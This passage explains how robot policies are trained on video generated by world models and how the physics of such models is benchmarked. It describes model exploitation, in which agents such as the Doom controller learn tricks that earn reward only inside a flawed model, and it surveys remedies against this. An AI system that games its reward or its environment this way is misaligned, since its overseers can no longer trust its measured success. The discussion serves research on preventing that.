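The team first trained an existing video model, usually WAN2.1, on recordings of the robot. This taught the model how that robot's joints move. The team kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones to preserve what it had learned from internet video, such as what pouring looks like.

Next, an engineer photographs the robot in front of a table and types an instruction, such as to pour water on a plant. The model generates a clip of the robot doing it. If the engineer moves the plant and takes another photograph, the model generates a different clip.

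The clip doesn't include motor commands, so a second network has to infer them. This network, called an inverse dynamics model, takes two frames and estimates the actions between them:

(aₜ, …, aₜ₊H₋₁) = IDM(oₜ, oₜ₊H)

Here o is a frame, a is an action and H is the number of actions to recover. The network learns from real recordings, where the actions are known, and then moves through the generated clip, estimating the actions. Jang and colleagues don't give it the instruction, so its estimates depend on how the robot moves in the clip, not on what the robot was supposed to do.

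The alternative is a latent action model, which learns its own action codes, as the first Genie model did. The team trained one on about 5,700 hours of robot and human video. The model doesn't need recorded commands from the target robot, but a policy trained on its codes still needs some real demonstrations to learn which commands to send to the joints.

Finally, the policy learns to produce the inferred actions when given the frame and the instruction. The generated clips lack the joint positions that a real robot would also provide, so the team fills in zeros, which didn't seem to hurt performance in early tests.

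### New verbs and new rooms

For the main experiment, the team started with 2,884 teleoperated recordings of a GR1 humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. They then generated 50 clips for each of 14 behaviours that weren't in the recordings, such as ironing a shirt, and trained the policy only on those clips.

A policy trained on the pick-and-place recordings scored 11.2% on average, and training on generated video raised the average to 43.2%. The robot's score rose from 0% to 90% at hitting a keyboard and from 0% to 55% at using a vacuum cleaner, but reached only 10% at closing a lunchbox. The scores include partial credit. In the pouring task, for example, picking up the bottle earned half a point even if no water came out.

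The team also photographed 10 places where the robot had never collected data and generated clips from the photographs. Across 13 tasks there, some familiar and some new, the policy trained with these clips averaged 28.5%, compared with 0% for the policy trained without them.

The robot learned to use a vacuum cleaner without anyone demonstrating it, which is impressive, but it relied on earlier training. The policy was based on GR00T N1, a general model for humanoids that NVIDIA had already trained, and the video model had learned from internet video. The baseline had never seen a demonstration of the new tasks, so the experiment shows that training on generated clips works much better than having no demonstrations of those tasks, but not how it compares with training on 50 real ones.

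In another experiment, GR00T N1 averaged 37% on hammering, wiping, folding and stacking with 10 real demonstrations per task (25 for folding). Adding 300 generated clips per task raised the average to about 46%, while using 100 real demonstrations instead raised it to 69%. The clips also helped on two other robots, a Franka arm and the cheap SO-100. They didn't help every policy on every task, and a smaller policy's hammering score fell from 35% to 15%. Some of these changes may be luck, since the humanoid had only 10 runs per task.

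### How much a generated clip is worth

To find out what happens with far more clips, Jang and colleagues generated 240,000 of them for 24 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa, a benchmark that runs in a physics engine. The policy trained on these clips together with ordinary demonstrations whose actions were known:

| Ordinary demonstrations per task | Success without generated clips | Success with 240,000 clips |
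|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 39.9% |
| 300 | 49.6% | 57.6% |

Success increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of clips. Doubling from 12,000 to 24,000 clips therefore helps about as much as doubling from 120,000 to 240,000, which takes ten times as many new clips.

The generated clips added 6 to 8 percentage points. Increasing the number of ordinary demonstrations from 100 to 300 per task, a total of 4,800 more, added over 17 points. Each ordinary demonstration therefore helped far more than each generated clip. A policy trained on generated clips alone reached 20.6%, slightly more than one trained on 30 ordinary demonstrations per task.

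Generating the clips took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 processor-minutes per clip. Generating a clip may still be cheaper than paying a teleoperator for a demonstration, but not if one demonstration is as useful as fifty clips.

Later systems gain more from each clip, partly by using movements with known commands. *RoboDream* (2026) takes movements from a public collection of robot recordings and generates video of them in the new setting. With 50 real demonstrations, its gains levelled off at about 200 generated ones. The researchers suggest that the borrowed movements may not be varied enough, or that flaws in the video limit the benefit of adding more.

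*DemoFoundry* (2026) runs the task in a physics simulator, which supplies the actions, and uses a video model to make the result look real. On three real-robot tasks, 50 generated demonstrations per task gave 60.0% success, almost the same as the 62.2% from 50 real ones. With 200 generated demonstrations per task, success reached 85.6%. The researchers estimate that each demonstration costs 77 cents to generate, or about $150 for 200, so it hardly matters if a real one is slightly better. However, a person or a coding agent has to build the task in a simulator first.

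### Plausible video, wrong movement

Suppose a single camera looks across a table at a gripper and a cup. In the picture, the fingers overlap the cup, although they are 3 centimetres in front of it. The video model has learned that cups rise when grippers close around them, so it shows the cup rising. The inverse dynamics model then correctly labels the arm's movement, but a robot that imitates this movement misses the cup.

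Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Grounded-Dreamer*. Their video model generated a successful grasp, but when they replayed the movement in a physics engine, the gripper was in the wrong place and the task failed. They also describe clips in which the robot's arm takes a shape its joints don't allow. Other grasps may touch the object in the right place but slip.

Video can look good and still contain these errors. In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight video models 101 manipulation tasks, extracted the gripper's path from each clip and had a simulated Franka arm follow it in MuJoCo. Several models produced some movements that worked, but visual quality was a poor predictor of success. Of the seven general-purpose generators, Google's Veo 3.1 scored highest for following the task and lowest for physical plausibility. That is worrying in a source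 of demonstrations, because the clips look like the right task even when the physics is wrong. Some of the failures in MuJoCo may have come from the path extraction, though, since it has to estimate depth from a flat picture.

The labels can also be wrong even when the video is accurate. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that its inverse dynamics model located the robot's wrist less accurately than a separate reconstruction of the hand. The researchers therefore corrected the wrist position geometrically and kept only the model's estimates for the fingers.

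To find the main source of error, Jang and colleagues replayed their inferred actions in a simulated copy of the GR1. They concluded that errors usually came from the video, not the labelling. Bad labels are still common enough to matter. In *RoboCurate*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) checked 400 clips by hand and found 27 in which the video was accurate but the actions didn't match it.

### Filtering and its price

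DreamGen trains on its clips without checking each one first. Its measure of data quality is how well the resulting policy performs, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. NVIDIA's product version, GR00T-Dreams, adds a filter based on a model called Cosmos Reason, according to NVIDIA's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models*. In 2026 the company also announced Cosmos Evaluator, a tool for scoring generated video, in *Synthetic Data is having a moment at GTC 2026*.

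Judging the video alone misses bad labels. Of the 27 clips that Kim and colleagues found, a filter that asked a vision-language model about the physics rejected only one. Their own filter, which rejected 19, replays the inferred actions in a simulator and uses a small network to compare the simulated robot's movement with the movement in the generated video. If the arm goes left in one video and right in the other, the filter discards the clip.

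They tested the effect on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, with 300 demonstrations per task for the final stage of training:

| Earlier training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 15.4% |
| With DreamGen clips | 19.5% |
| With more varied clips, unfiltered | 22.7% |
| With more varied clips, filtered by replay | 29.3% |

Two filters that used only the video scored 22.8% and 23.0%, hardly better than no filter. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, replay filtering raised success only from 34.0% to 34.6%. Filtering seems to matter most to teams with little real data, which are also the most likely to want generated clips. Kim and colleagues still used the rejected clips, training the policy on everything first and on only the clips that passed the filter for the last sixth of that stage.

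A strict filter also rejects good clips. Kim and colleagues tested their filter on 500 pairs of videos, 100 of which they had deliberately mismatched. At a setting that kept 300 of the 400 good pairs, the filter also accepted about 42 of the mismatched ones.

An engineer can instead generate several clips and keep the best. Kim and colleagues did this for a real humanoid, ALLEX, choosing each clip from four candidates. They had 48 real demonstrations of moving a can and none of the other two tasks. Average success was 13.9% with real data alone, 27.8% with DreamGen's method and 38.9% with the best of four. The robot couldn't pour from a can at all with real data alone, but it scored 12.5% with DreamGen's method and 25% with the best of four. However, generating four clips to keep one takes about four times the computing, and this comparison doesn't show whether training on all four would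 have worked as well.

The replay in RoboCurate includes the robot but not the objects it handles, so it can confirm that the arm moved as shown, but not that an object such as a cup would have moved with it. Jiang and colleagues reconstruct the objects from photographs, replay each movement with them in a physics engine, and keep the clip only if the task succeeds.

The researchers needed no teleoperation, only photographs and 100 to 150 simulated runs per task to train the two models. On seven real tasks, their better policy averaged 55% after training on 50 verified clips per task, compared with 64% after 50 real demonstrations and 9% after raw simulation. In unfamiliar conditions, training on the clips gave 49%, compared with 16% for the real demonstrations. Much of that difference is probably because the researchers varied the lighting and tablecloths in the generated images. Someone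 collecting real demonstrations could vary those too, but that would take more work.

This check requires a physics engine, which generated video was supposed to make unnecessary. Jang and colleagues chose tasks such as folding towels and wiping up liquid partly because simulators handle them badly. A replay of one of these tasks may fail only because the simulated towel is inaccurate, so the filter is least reliable for the tasks where generated video would be most useful.

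Some researchers try to repair bad clips or prevent them. *CASTER* (2026) starts from the movement in a generated video and adjusts it in a digital twin until the object moves as intended without collisions. *EVA* (2026) trains the video model with feedback from the inverse dynamics model. According to *VeriTouch* (2026), EVA rewards smooth actions that stay within speed and acceleration limits. This should produce fewer impossible arm movements, but a smooth, slow movement can still miss the cup.

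### What Genie 4 could add

A DreamGen clip follows one instruction throughout. Genie 4 accepts new instructions while a scene is running, so an engineer could add a person who slides a cup away as the robot reaches for it. If the generated robot then followed the cup, the clip would demonstrate a recovery. Policies that have only imitated smooth successes often do badly after a small mistake, because none of their demonstrations started from the situation the mistake created.

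She could also branch the scene by using a frame from the first version as the starting image for a second, so that the cup tips over in one and stays upright in the other. An ordinary video model can do this too. Genie 4's advantage is that it can respond to the change within one continuous scene.

*VeriTouch* describes TACO, a method that could help choose which branches to generate. It searches real runs for moments when the robot is close to failing and generates short corrective clips from there. These clips would probably teach a robot more than surprises an engineer invents.

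The movement in Genie 4's video would still have to complete the task when a real robot performs it. DeepMind hasn't published any test of this for Genie 4, such as replaying its checkers moves on a simulated Apollo.

Genie 4 would also have to depict the right robot accurately. When Jang and colleagues tested WAN2.1 without adapting it to the GR1 robot, an automatic judge found that none of its clips of new behaviours followed the instruction, compared with 72% after adaptation. Genie 4 is newer, but if it generates a UR5 arm with a forearm that is 5% too long, an inverse dynamics model trained on real recordings will infer the wrong joint angles. Outside developers can't retrain Genie 4 to fix this.

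A team would still have to train the inverse dynamics model on real recordings of the robot with its commands, and find a way to filter the clips. Genie 4 doesn't supply the camera and object positions needed to replay a grasp. Because drift gets worse after several complex edits, the filter may also have to reject the clips with the most interesting interruptions.

Other video models are starting to handle actions directly. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 processes video and action data in one system and can generate training data, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, which predicts the video and the robot's actions together and controls the robot itself, updating its actions seven times a second. It generalised to unfamiliar verbs and motions more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action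 models, and 30 minutes of recordings were enough to adapt it to a new robot. A team training a robot arm would save more work with a video model that already produces commands than with one that can change the weather mid-simulation.

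## Dreamer 4 and Ctrl-World: learning inside a world model

In DreamGen, a policy learns from finished clips that its actions can't change. A policy can also practise inside a world model, as SIMA 2 did in Genie 3, by sending commands and receiving the frames the model predicts. Researchers call this training in imagination.

### How a policy practises in predictions

Suppose an engineer wants an arm to get better at pushing a cup onto a mark. She starts with a real camera image of the table, and the policy and the world model run in a closed loop from there, as in the Veo tests. When this imagined run ends, a reward model (usually a network that estimates success from images) scores it. A training algorithm then makes the actions from high-scoring runs more likely and those from low-scoring runs less likely, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted policy. The real robot is needed only to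 record training data for the world model, provide starting images and run a final test.

A mistake by the model does more damage here than in DreamGen, where a faulty clip is one bad example among thousands. As *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out, imagined runs follow the current policy, so errors compound along the paths it chooses. If the model shows the cup moving when the robot has narrowly missed it, and the miss earns a reward, the policy will learn to miss in the same way more often in the next batch of imagined runs.

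### The agent that put out fireballs

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber demonstrated both the method and its main weakness with a task from the shooting game *Doom*. The agent must dodge fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent dies. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside those predictions.

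In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed. These movements have no such effect in *Doom* itself. This is called model exploitation, and it was easier here because the controller had access to the network's internal state.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness to the predictions, using a setting called temperature:

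| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent with the best score in the model did slightly worse in the real game than an agent that acts at random, which scores 210. At that setting, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn from. More randomness made the model harder than the game and made tricks less reliable. But Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing the agents in the real game, which is much harder to do with a robot arm than in *Doom*.

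### Dreamer 4: diamonds without playing

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues presented in September 2025, was the first agent to get a diamond in *Minecraft* without practicing in the live game. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. To get a diamond, a player must chop wood, make a wooden pickaxe, then a stone one, then an iron one, and dig deep, among other steps. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

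The 2-billion-parameter world model first learned to predict frames from earlier frames and actions. Hafner and colleagues then added outputs that predict the player's next action and the reward for a given task, so the system could imitate the players. Finally, they improved the policy by trial and error in imagined runs that started from moments in the recordings. Another output estimated the rewards that would come after a run ended, so short runs could train the policy to reach distant goals.

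The part of the network that predicts frames receives the actions but not the task, which avoids the circularity of the captioned Genie 4 scenes. To keep the model from being too optimistic, Hafner and colleagues trained the frame predictions on evenly sampled play, even though in the same phase they trained the policy to imitate mainly the stretches of play that completed a task.

The Dreamer 4 agent played 1,000 hour-long test games, each in a new world and with an empty inventory. It got a diamond in about seven of them (0.7%), made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, and made an iron one in 29%. A policy built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, which only imitated the same players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT trained on about 100 times as much data but rarely got further than making sticks.

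Seven diamonds are a milestone but weak evidence about reliability. The iron pickaxe results are more informative, because the difference between 29% and 11% comes from hundreds of games. Training in imagination also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially at the harder steps. However, the agent followed a fixed list of subtasks, so it didn't have to work out that it needed iron before diamonds.

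The model generates 21 frames a second on a single H100 graphics processor, just above *Minecraft*'s 20, though training took between 256 and 1,024 of Google's AI chips. People who played inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier *Minecraft* model tested. But it can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and items in the inventory sometimes change. Hafner and colleagues couldn't run the same comparison on Genie 3 because it accepted only camera movements and a general "interact" button.

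Their experiment with missing action labels may be their most important result for robotics. They trained the model on all the video but supplied the actions for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of how well the predicted frames matched the real ones, the model achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement from having all the actions. With 10 hours, it achieved 53% and 75%. A company that can retrain a large video model might therefore need only a modest number of recordings with action labels to add motor control. This is less certain for robots than for *Minecraft*, where the same key does the same thing for every player. Hafner and colleagues also trained a version of the model on robot recordings. People could steer a simulated arm in it to pick up objects or flip a bowl, but the researchers didn't report training a robot policy in it.

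### Ctrl-World: imagined successes for a real arm

A month later, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) did improve a real robot's policy this way in *Ctrl-World*. They started from Stable Video Diffusion, a video model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it on DROID, a public collection of 95,599 runs by one type of robot arm in 564 scenes. The collection includes about 19,000 failed runs as well as successful demonstrations.

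Ctrl-World takes one second of commanded arm positions at a time and predicts the view from three cameras, including one on the wrist. It also receives seven earlier frames, each labelled with the arm's position at the time. When the arm returns to an earlier position, the model can use the old frame to fill in what was there. Imagined runs stayed consistent for more than 20 seconds, while DeepMind's Veo tests lasted eight seconds.

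The policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. It tends to respond the same way to the same image and instruction, so repeating a failed attempt would usually fail again. The team therefore reworded the instructions or moved the arm to a random starting position. If the policy doesn't recognise a "glove", for example, asking for a "cloth" may get the right object into the box. The team generated 400 imagined runs per task, and human judges kept 25 to 50 successful ones for the policy to imitate.

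On the real robot, average success rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. The gain was largest when the robot had to choose an object by its position on the table (29% to 88%) and smallest when it had to fold a towel in a particular direction (58% to 80%).

This is a large gain for a method that needed no new real demonstrations, but the policy mostly learned what instructions meant, not how to handle objects better. Guo and colleagues expect that the world model isn't accurate enough to improve physical skill on familiar instructions. For example, the policy closed a laptop in 70% of real attempts but only 5% of imagined ones, so it would have had few successes to learn from if it had practised in the model.

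Using human judges also made exploitation harder, because there was no reward model for the policy to learn to fool. But if each run lasts 20 seconds, someone has to watch more than two hours of video per task.

### Trial and error for robot policies

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, replaced the judges with a reward model and let the policy learn from failures as well as successes. From one real starting image, they generate a group of imagined runs and give each a reward R of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training signal for run i, its advantage, compares it with the rest of the group:

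Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

If two of eight runs succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training favours the actions in the two successful runs. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the algorithm discards the group because there is nothing to compare. To do this on a real table, someone would have to put every object back in exactly the same place for each of the eight runs.

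The team trained its world model on a large public collection of robot recordings. Most of these show successes, so the model predicted failures poorly until the team trained it further on the policy's own attempts. On four tasks in a physics simulator, 128 such attempts were enough to raise average success from 33.6% to 47.1%. With the same number of attempts, trial-and-error learning without a world model reached only 33.2%.

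The policy also learned to recover from mistakes. In one task, it had to fit a square piece over a stick. When the piece jammed, the original policy kept pushing until time ran out, while the trained policy lifted the piece, realigned it and tried again, a recovery that no demonstration had shown. On a real robot, with 5 millimetres of clearance, success rose from 16 of 30 attempts (53%) to 21 of 30 (70%). Two equally good policies would show a gap this large about one time in five.

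*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence. On three tasks with a real Franka arm, with 30 attempts at each, the average success rate was 51.1% for the original policy, 64.5% with WMPO and 80.0% with WoVR. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, the rates were only 15.5%, 18.9% and 28.9%. WoVR doubled the Piper's success rate at folding a towel, but only from three successes to six.

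Two other papers from 2026 also report gains on real robots. *World-VLA-Loop* raised success on two tasks by 36.7% and 26.6% after two rounds of training both the policy and the world model. *World-Gymnast* tested its policies on the real robots of AutoEval, the automated testing system. According to Hou and colleagues, it showed that practice in a video model can beat both further imitation and practice in a conventional simulator. The comparison with a simulator matters because a physics engine is the obvious alternative to a world model, and few of these experiments compare the two.

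### How small errors add up

A rough calculation shows how quickly rare errors can spoil a long run. Suppose a world model generates 24 frames a second, as Genie 3 does, and each frame has a probability p of a consequential error, such as a cup that moves before the gripper touches it. If the errors are independent, the chance that a run of n frames has none is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance of an error per frame | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
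|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.07% | about 1 in 2 million |
| 0.01% | 98% | 87% | 75% |

If a model has a 0.5% chance of an error in each frame, only about 30% of its 10-second runs will have no errors. At a 0.01% chance per frame, about 75% of two-minute runs will have none. These error rates are illustrative, not measurements of any Genie model.

Real errors aren't independent. They cluster around contact, so a run where the arm only moves through the air may nearly always be free of errors, while one with five grasps is much worse than the average suggests. Because of drift, one error often leads to another. Training also steers a policy toward the errors that earn rewards.

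The simulation lemma, a standard result in the theory of trial-and-error learning, limits how much such errors can distort a policy's score. A policy's value V is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V_real − V_model| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

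Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward at any step, and ε_T is the largest error in the predicted next-state probabilities for any state and policy. The error for one state is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. For example, if a cup really slides 70% of the time and topples 30% of the time, and the model predicts 69.5% and 30.5%, the error is 0.01.

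Suppose γ is 0.99, the rewards are exact and ε_T is 0.01. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and the lemma allows an error of up to 49.5. A policy that scores 80 in the model could score as little as 30.5 in the real environment. Long tasks are especially risky because doubling the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly quadruples the possible error.

The lemma can also be far too pessimistic. At Dreamer 4's discount of 0.997, the same ε_T gives a maximum error of 554, although no policy can be worth more than 333. Lobel and Parr fix this by tracking how much of the real and predicted probabilities still overlaps after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. With ε_T = 0.01, that is 0.995ᵗ, the same formula as in the first row of the table. Their tighter bound is

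|V_real − V_model| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

and it reduces the 49.5 to 33.1. For the policy that is best in the model, the loss compared with the best real policy can be twice as large, or 66.2. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound on the error in a policy's value holds in every case.

Both bounds describe the worst case, and engineers can't simply plug in a number for Genie 4. Taken literally, the bounds treat two frames that differ by one pixel as different states, so ε_T could be near its maximum of 2 even for a video that looks perfect. Engineers would have to decide which differences matter, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup, and measure those.

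### Remedies for model exploitation

One remedy is to keep imagined runs short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, started short runs from many points in real data and avoided the usual failures of longer ones. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that such studies use fewer than about 10 steps because error can grow with the square of the run's length. At 25 actions a second, 10 steps last 0.4 seconds, which may be enough to close a gripper but not to put a cup on a shelf.

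A run that stops before the task is finished also has no outcome to score. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes rewards hard to define and easy to exploit, so WMPO generates complete attempts. As a compromise, WoVR starts some runs just before the current policy tends to fail, for instance as the gripper reaches the object, so the model has less time to make errors before that point. *Rollback* (2026) returns to intermediate points in imagined runs and tries different actions from there. This resembles saving and restoring the state in a physics engine, although the restored history may already contain errors.

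Engineers can also penalise the policy for going where the model is unreliable. They train several copies of the model, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the adjusted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is the uncertainty about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a gentle push earns 0.8 and the copies nearly agree on the result (u = 0.1), while a hard flick earns 1.0 but they disagree widely (u = 0.9). With λ = 0.5, the push is worth 0.75 and the flick 0.55, so the policy learns to push.

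The penalty should apply only to uncertainty that more data could reduce. A policy shouldn't lose reward just because a mug could be either full or empty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) makes this distinction for real robots. Each copy of the model predicts how random the outcome is, while disagreement between the copies measures the uncertainty due to limited data.

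*MOPO* (2020), which introduced this kind of penalty, proves that the resulting policy can match any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small enough. The proof requires an uncertainty estimate that reliably reflects the model's error, and disagreement between models doesn't guarantee that. For example, five models trained on the same videos may all show a near miss as a hit. Running five large video models would also take about five times as much compute as running one.

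A less demanding safeguard is to keep the policy close to the one it started from. Dreamer 4 does this, and *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) combines it with short runs, on the grounds that a competent policy needs only fine adjustments. WMPO removed this constraint to encourage new behaviour. That may have helped the policy learn to lift and realign a jammed piece, but it also gives the policy more room to exploit the world model's errors.

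Fresh real data seems to be the best remedy so far, because it corrects the model in the situations the current policy reaches. WoVR trains its first world model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy in each set of simulated benchmark tasks, then updates it with 1,000 attempts by the improved policy. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such data on Ctrl-World by replaying recorded commands from 50 clips that involved contact, 20 of which had ended in failure on the real robot. A version adapted only with expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After training on the policy's own attempts as well, it made this mistake once, but it showed 4 of the 30 real successes as failures, up from 2.

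This makes a big difference to training. Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts, of which 20 would succeed on the real robot. At the rates in VLAW's test, the demonstration-only model would show about 63 successes, 44 of them false. The updated model would show about 21, of which 4 would be false. (One mistake in 20 is a small sample, so the true rate could well be 10% or more.)

VLAW's final policies were 39.2 percentage points better than the original at tasks such as scooping peanuts and erasing a whiteboard. Only 11.6 of those points came from adding imagined runs. Most of the rest apparently came from the real attempts, 50 per type of task in each of two rounds, so the imagined runs were a useful supplement to practice on the robot but did not replace it.

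The method can fail even with fresh data. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a decline when its researchers reproduced VLAW's procedure. They now keep an imagined run only if the task appears to progress and the video is consistent with the commanded actions. Without the check on actions, a policy can learn to associate a good result with commands that didn't produce it.

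Outside developers could use few of these remedies with Genie 4. They could keep runs short and generate several videos from the same image to see how much the results vary, though the variation would reflect both real ambiguity and gaps in what the model has learned. They can't retrain the model on their robot's failed attempts, the remedy with the best results on real robot arms.

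## Measuring the physics of generated worlds

Outside developers can't retrain Genie 4, but they could measure how far its physics departs from reality. Researchers have built several tests for this. In most of them, a video model receives a picture of the moment before an event, such as a ball rolling towards some dominoes, and generates what follows. Researchers then compare the result with footage of the real event or with the output of a physics engine. Video models have improved since the first tests, but they still get speeds and chain reactions wrong. Genie 4 doesn't seem to have a published score on any of these tests.

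### Copying a similar case

A model trained on videos of millions of falling objects may have learned how gravity works, or it may just copy the most similar fall in its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video models from scratch on up to 3 million simple clips of balls rolling, colliding or falling in an arc, made with a two-dimensional physics engine. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. They measured error as the average difference between the ball's velocity in the generated video and its correct velocity.

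For a ball rolling at constant speed, the error was 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the range of the training clips, close to the 0.010 that the measurement method alone produces. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Larger models and more clips didn't fix this.

A model trained on fast balls that moved in both directions could make a slow ball turn around for no reason. One trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball. From mistakes like these, Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the closest training example, matching it by colour first, then size, velocity and shape. That order is bad for a robot, which can usually ignore an object's colour but not its shape.

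More data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. When the number of training clips rose from 600,000 to 6 million, the share of videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. This is encouraging because a household robot mostly encounters familiar things in new arrangements. But a policy that learns by trial and error will also try unusually fast or clumsy movements, which may fall outside the range of the training videos.

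These were tiny models by current standards, so the numbers themselves say little about Genie 4.

### Sixty-six real experiments

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) compared the output of large video models with real footage. They ran 66 experiments twice each and filmed them from three angles. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of dominoes. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, gives a model up to three seconds of a clip, or just one frame, and compares the five seconds it generates next with the real footage.

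Three of the four measures depend on where the picture changes. If R is the set of pixels where something moved in the real video and G is the same set for the generated video, the simplest measure is

spatial overlap = |R ∩ G| / |R ∪ G|

The next two also account for when and how much each area moved, and the fourth compares pixel values directly. Two real takes of the same experiment don't match perfectly, so Motamed and colleagues scaled the scores to give a second real take 100. For example, two real takes had a spatial overlap of 0.678, while the best model, Google's VideoPoet, reached 0.204.

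VideoPoet's total score was 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora came last of eight with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, compared with 50% for guessing. Realism and physics scores were not significantly correlated across the eight models, although with so few models the test could have detected only a strong correlation. In one clip by another model, Runway Gen 3, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

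The test was somewhat harsh on Sora because its videos often cut to a new camera angle, and the measures count a cut as a huge amount of wrong motion.

### Scores in 2026

Some of Physics-IQ's prompts were unclear or wrong, and some of its footage contained irrelevant movement. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, corrected these problems and changed the scoring so that every clip counts equally. They then ran six newer models, each starting from a single frame, on both versions:

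| Model | Original test | Verified test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

In the 2025 study, the best model that started from a single frame scored 22.8 on the original test, so 35.4 is modest progress. The record on the original test is 62.6, set by a method that adds a second, non-generative world model to guide the video generator.

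Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test in a single run in October 2025, but 12.7 with the same prompts in April 2026. This drop is a warning to anyone who plans to rely on a model that runs on another company's servers. A robotics team using Genie 4 would have to test its physics repeatedly.

Rädsch and colleagues write that a good prompt should describe the experiment without giving away the result, like an exam question. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple might otherwise fall only because the text said it would. Anyone testing Genie 4 would therefore have to keep the outcome out of Gemini's captions.

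A score based on overlapping pixels doesn't show which physical quantity is wrong. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 1,560 trials with millimetre-precise motion capture and measured properties such as the objects' mass, friction and stiffness. It tested six video models on five tasks with rigid objects. The models often produced motion of the right mathematical form but with the wrong acceleration. They also got the timing of oscillations and the transfer of momentum wrong.

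An error in friction is easy to miss by eye. Suppose a cube slides from rest down a 30-degree slope. Its acceleration is g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is 9.81 m/s², θ is the slope's angle and μ is the friction coefficient. In the first half second, the cube slides 35 centimetres if μ is 0.25 and 8 centimetres if μ is 0.5. In a video of either case, the cube would speed up smoothly, and a viewer who didn't know the friction would accept it.

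Wang and colleagues also tested three physics engines on 14 tasks, and none was accurate on all of them. The largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving fabric and soft solids. The engines used measured properties but otherwise default settings, so an expert could probably have gotten better results. Still, a physics engine is an imperfect standard for judging Genie.

*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test to Genie 4 because it covers interactive models. It uses Unity, a game engine, as the standard. The researchers built nine scenes in Unity and sent equivalent commands to Unity and to six world models, including Project Genie, which was apparently still running Genie 3. In the domino scene, an object has to roll, hit a domino, topple it and start a cascade. Project Genie's direction of motion matched the commands almost perfectly, but a vision-language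 model classified only 3 of 15 runs as showing the complete chain of events.

Some of those failures could be judging errors. But the same judge scored the Unity videos, and the reported p-value of 0.0007 is consistent with about 13 of 15 passing, so judging errors probably explain only a small part of the gap. With only 15 runs, though, the 95% confidence interval for Project Genie's success rate is wide, from 4% to 48%.

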